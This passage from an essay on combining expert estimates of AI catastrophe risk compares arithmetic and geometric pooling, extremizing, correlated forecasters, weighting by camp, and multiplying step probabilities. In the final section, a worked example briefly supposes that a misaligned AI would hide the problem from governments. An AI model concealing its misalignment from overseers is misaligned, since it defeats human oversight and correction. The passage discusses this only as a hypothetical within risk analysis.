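Newer models have the same problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models, using 113 resolved questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it lowered the score most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were very similar. The researchers chose and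 scored the combinations on the same questions, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, someone who has already heard from 59 safety leaders would probably learn more from a competent skeptic than from a sixtieth leader.

### Two ways to average the camps

If we count each side of the 2023 adversarial collaboration once, with the concerned group at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 10.1%.

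The geometric mean of odds gives an answer about one-sixth as large. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so the two estimates become 0.25 and 0.0012. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of about 1.7%.

| Concerned group | Skeptics | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
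| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one camp's model is roughly correct and we have no idea which. Then there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%. It hardly matters whether the skeptics say 0.12% or 0.012%, because nearly all of the danger comes from the possibility that they are wrong.

A tenfold change in one person's odds changes the geometric mean by the same factor whether those odds are high or low. This is reasonable if a very low estimate reflects very strong evidence, but dangerous if it reflects overconfidence. A single answer of 0% would make the pooled figure zero.

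In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew give a more technical reason to favor the geometric mean. If everyone learns the same fact, the result is the same whether they revise their opinions before or after pooling them. The arithmetic mean lacks this property if the weights stay fixed. Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this counts heavily against it, because the weights arguably should change. In their example, two equally good judges of horse racing disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When they learn that it did, the one who thought it had won deserves more weight.

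The adversarial collaboration asked about an event that could change the weights in this way. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that testers would find certain dangerous abilities in AI by 2030, and the skeptics gave 1%. If the camps start with equal weights and testers find those abilities, the concerned group's weight should rise to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 96%

If testers find nothing by then, it should fall to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.99), or about 43%. But this calculation assumes that each camp's view is a single model, so a camp that is right about AI's abilities is also more likely to be right about governments.

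The geometric mean of odds can also give inconsistent results. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The numbers can be rescaled to total 100%, but then the pooled chance of a catastrophe can depend on whether the survey lists takeover and misuse separately or as one event.

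Commenters on that essay replied that the geometric mean has been more accurate than the arithmetic mean on Metaculus questions. That is good evidence about ordinary forecasting questions, but there is no comparable record for rare catastrophes. The arithmetic mean also suits decisions about spending, because expected losses rise in proportion to probability. It seems the better default for two camps that disagree this deeply. Its main weakness is that, with equal weights, the pooled figure is always at least half of the higher estimate. A camp that claims 90% guarantees a result of at least 45%, so the choice of weights needs to be justified.

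### When a pooled figure should be more extreme

Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the individual estimates. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability should also be 2/3. If they saw separate flips of it, the combined odds are 4 to 1, so the probability should be 4/5. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the forecasts cannot give the right answer in both.

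Forecasters call the adjustment from 2/3 to 4/5 "extremizing" because it usually pushes an average toward 0 or 1. According to Satopää and colleagues, a larger push makes sense when a group is diverse and expert, and a smaller one when its members collaborate or share resources.

Whether combining people's separate evidence should raise or lower the estimate depends on the probability they started with. "Average probabilities, not log odds" gives an example with two experts who each estimate 25% from separate evidence. If both started at 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and the pooled estimate should be 10%. If both started at 10%, each has found evidence for it, and the pooled estimate should be 50%.

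Double counting can therefore cause large errors in estimates of AI risk. Suppose two safety researchers both started at 1% and now say 20%. Their pooled estimate should be about 86% if they found separate evidence of equal strength, but only 20% if the same essay persuaded them both. Members of one camp have usually read much of the same material, so their pooled estimate should be adjusted little, if at all, away from the average. An adjustment is also hard to justify when pooling across camps, because participants in the collaboration already knew most of each other's arguments.

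### Grouping people before pooling

Epidemiologists faced a similar problem when they combined models of Covid. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) reports that an ensemble of 28 models had an error 34% below that of a simple baseline, while the best single model's error was 33% below. In a sample of models that forecast case numbers, errors correlated at about 0.60 on average, and at 0.82 within three clusters of similar models. If 28 weak models had independent errors, combining them could have reduced the error by about 82%, far more than the actual improvement, because averaging divides a typical error by the square root of the number of models. The paper mistakenly puts this figure at 97%. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest, among other things, grouping similar models before combining them.

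The same approach works for people:

1. **Group people by what shapes their answers.** Useful information includes what they read, whom they defer to, where they work and how they answer the cruxes. Grouping them by P(doom) alone would separate people who reason alike and combine people who don't.
2. **Pool within each camp.** The median is a sensible choice because one extreme answer can't move it far.
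3. **Choose weights for the camps and give the reason.** Do this before seeing the pooled figure.
4. **Report the spread.** Publish each camp's figure and the range within it, along with the pooled figure and how it changes under other reasonable weights.

A camp's size is a poor reason to give it more weight. Suppose one camp has 59 members and another has 11, everyone is equally accurate, and errors correlate at 0.6 within each camp but not between them. The error of the pooled estimate is then smallest when the larger camp gets 51% of the weight and the smaller one gets 49%.

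If we ignore the camps and count every person equally, the result depends on how many people from each camp were invited. In this table, every concerned person says 20% and every skeptic says 0.12%.

| Who is invited | Arithmetic mean of everyone | Geometric mean of everyone's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 concerned, 11 skeptics | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 59 concerned, 11 skeptics | 16.9% | 9.8% |
| 11 concerned, 59 skeptics | 3.2% | 0.3% |

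Weighting the two camps equally gives all three guest lists the same figures as the top row. The even split in the real project was deliberate. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited people who strongly disagreed, and found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community. The even split therefore does not show how opinion divides among AI experts in general, and the design left little room for people with intermediate views.

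Whoever runs the survey still influences the result after grouping, because they have to decide what counts as a camp. Adding an equally weighted third camp at 90%, which is close to MIRI's estimate for a world without a strong government response, would raise the arithmetic mean from 10.1% to 36.7%. Splitting one camp in two would double its influence unless the halves shared its original weight. A fair test for counting a new camp separately is whether it reaches its answer through separate evidence or reasoning, or only states a familiar conclusion more strongly.

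Past accuracy is the best reason to weight opinions unequally, but only if it was on similar questions. Without such a record, equal weights are a convention, so the results under other weights are worth showing. As the concerned group's weight rises from 25% to 75%, the arithmetic mean rises from 5% to 15% and the geometric mean from 0.5% to 6%.

Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss giving a range instead of a single number, which here would be 0.12% to 20%. A range is often enough to make a decision. A precaution worth taking at a risk of 0.1% is justified on either camp's estimate. But if a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 5%, the decision depends on which camp is closer to the truth, and a single pooled figure would not show this.

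### Pooling the parts and multiplying them

Some analysts divide a catastrophe into steps, average people's answers for each step, and multiply the averages. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if alignment fails and governments fail to act. Ana gives each failure a 90% chance, and Ben gives each 10%. Both consider the two failures independent.

| | Alignment fails | Governments fail | Both fail |
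|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 25%, but the average of their estimates for both failures is 41%. The gap comes from the correlation between their answers:

average of the products = product of the averages + r × SD₁ × SD₂

Here *r* is 1 and both SDs are 40 points, so the last term is 0.16. If Ana had instead said 90% and 10%, and Ben 10% and 90%, each would have put the chance of both failures at 9%, and multiplying the averages would have been too pessimistic.

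Elkin and Pettigrew describe a theorem behind this. If two people both think two questions are independent, the questions will almost never be independent in a weighted average of their views, unless both people give the same probability for one of the questions or one person gets all the weight. In the example, learning that alignment had failed would suggest that Ana was the better judge, which would raise the pooled chance that governments fail from 50% to 82% (0.41/0.50).

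Whether 41% or 25% is the better estimate depends on why Ana's two answers go together. If both follow from a model that may be correct, being right on one question should increase our trust in her answer to the other, and 41% is right. If she is gloomy about everything, being right about alignment is no evidence that she judges governments well. It is then more reasonable to multiply the separately pooled answers, which gives 25%, though preferably after giving more weight on each question to people who have studied it.

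The steps themselves can also be linked. Suppose everyone agrees that alignment and governments each have a 50% chance of failing, but that the chance for governments rises to 80% if alignment fails, because a misaligned AI would hide the problem. The chance of both failing is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, but multiplying the two overall figures would again give 25%. To avoid this mistake, a survey should ask how likely governments are to fail *if* alignment fails. It should also ask each person for the chance of both failing, so that analysts can compare that answer with the multiplied figure.
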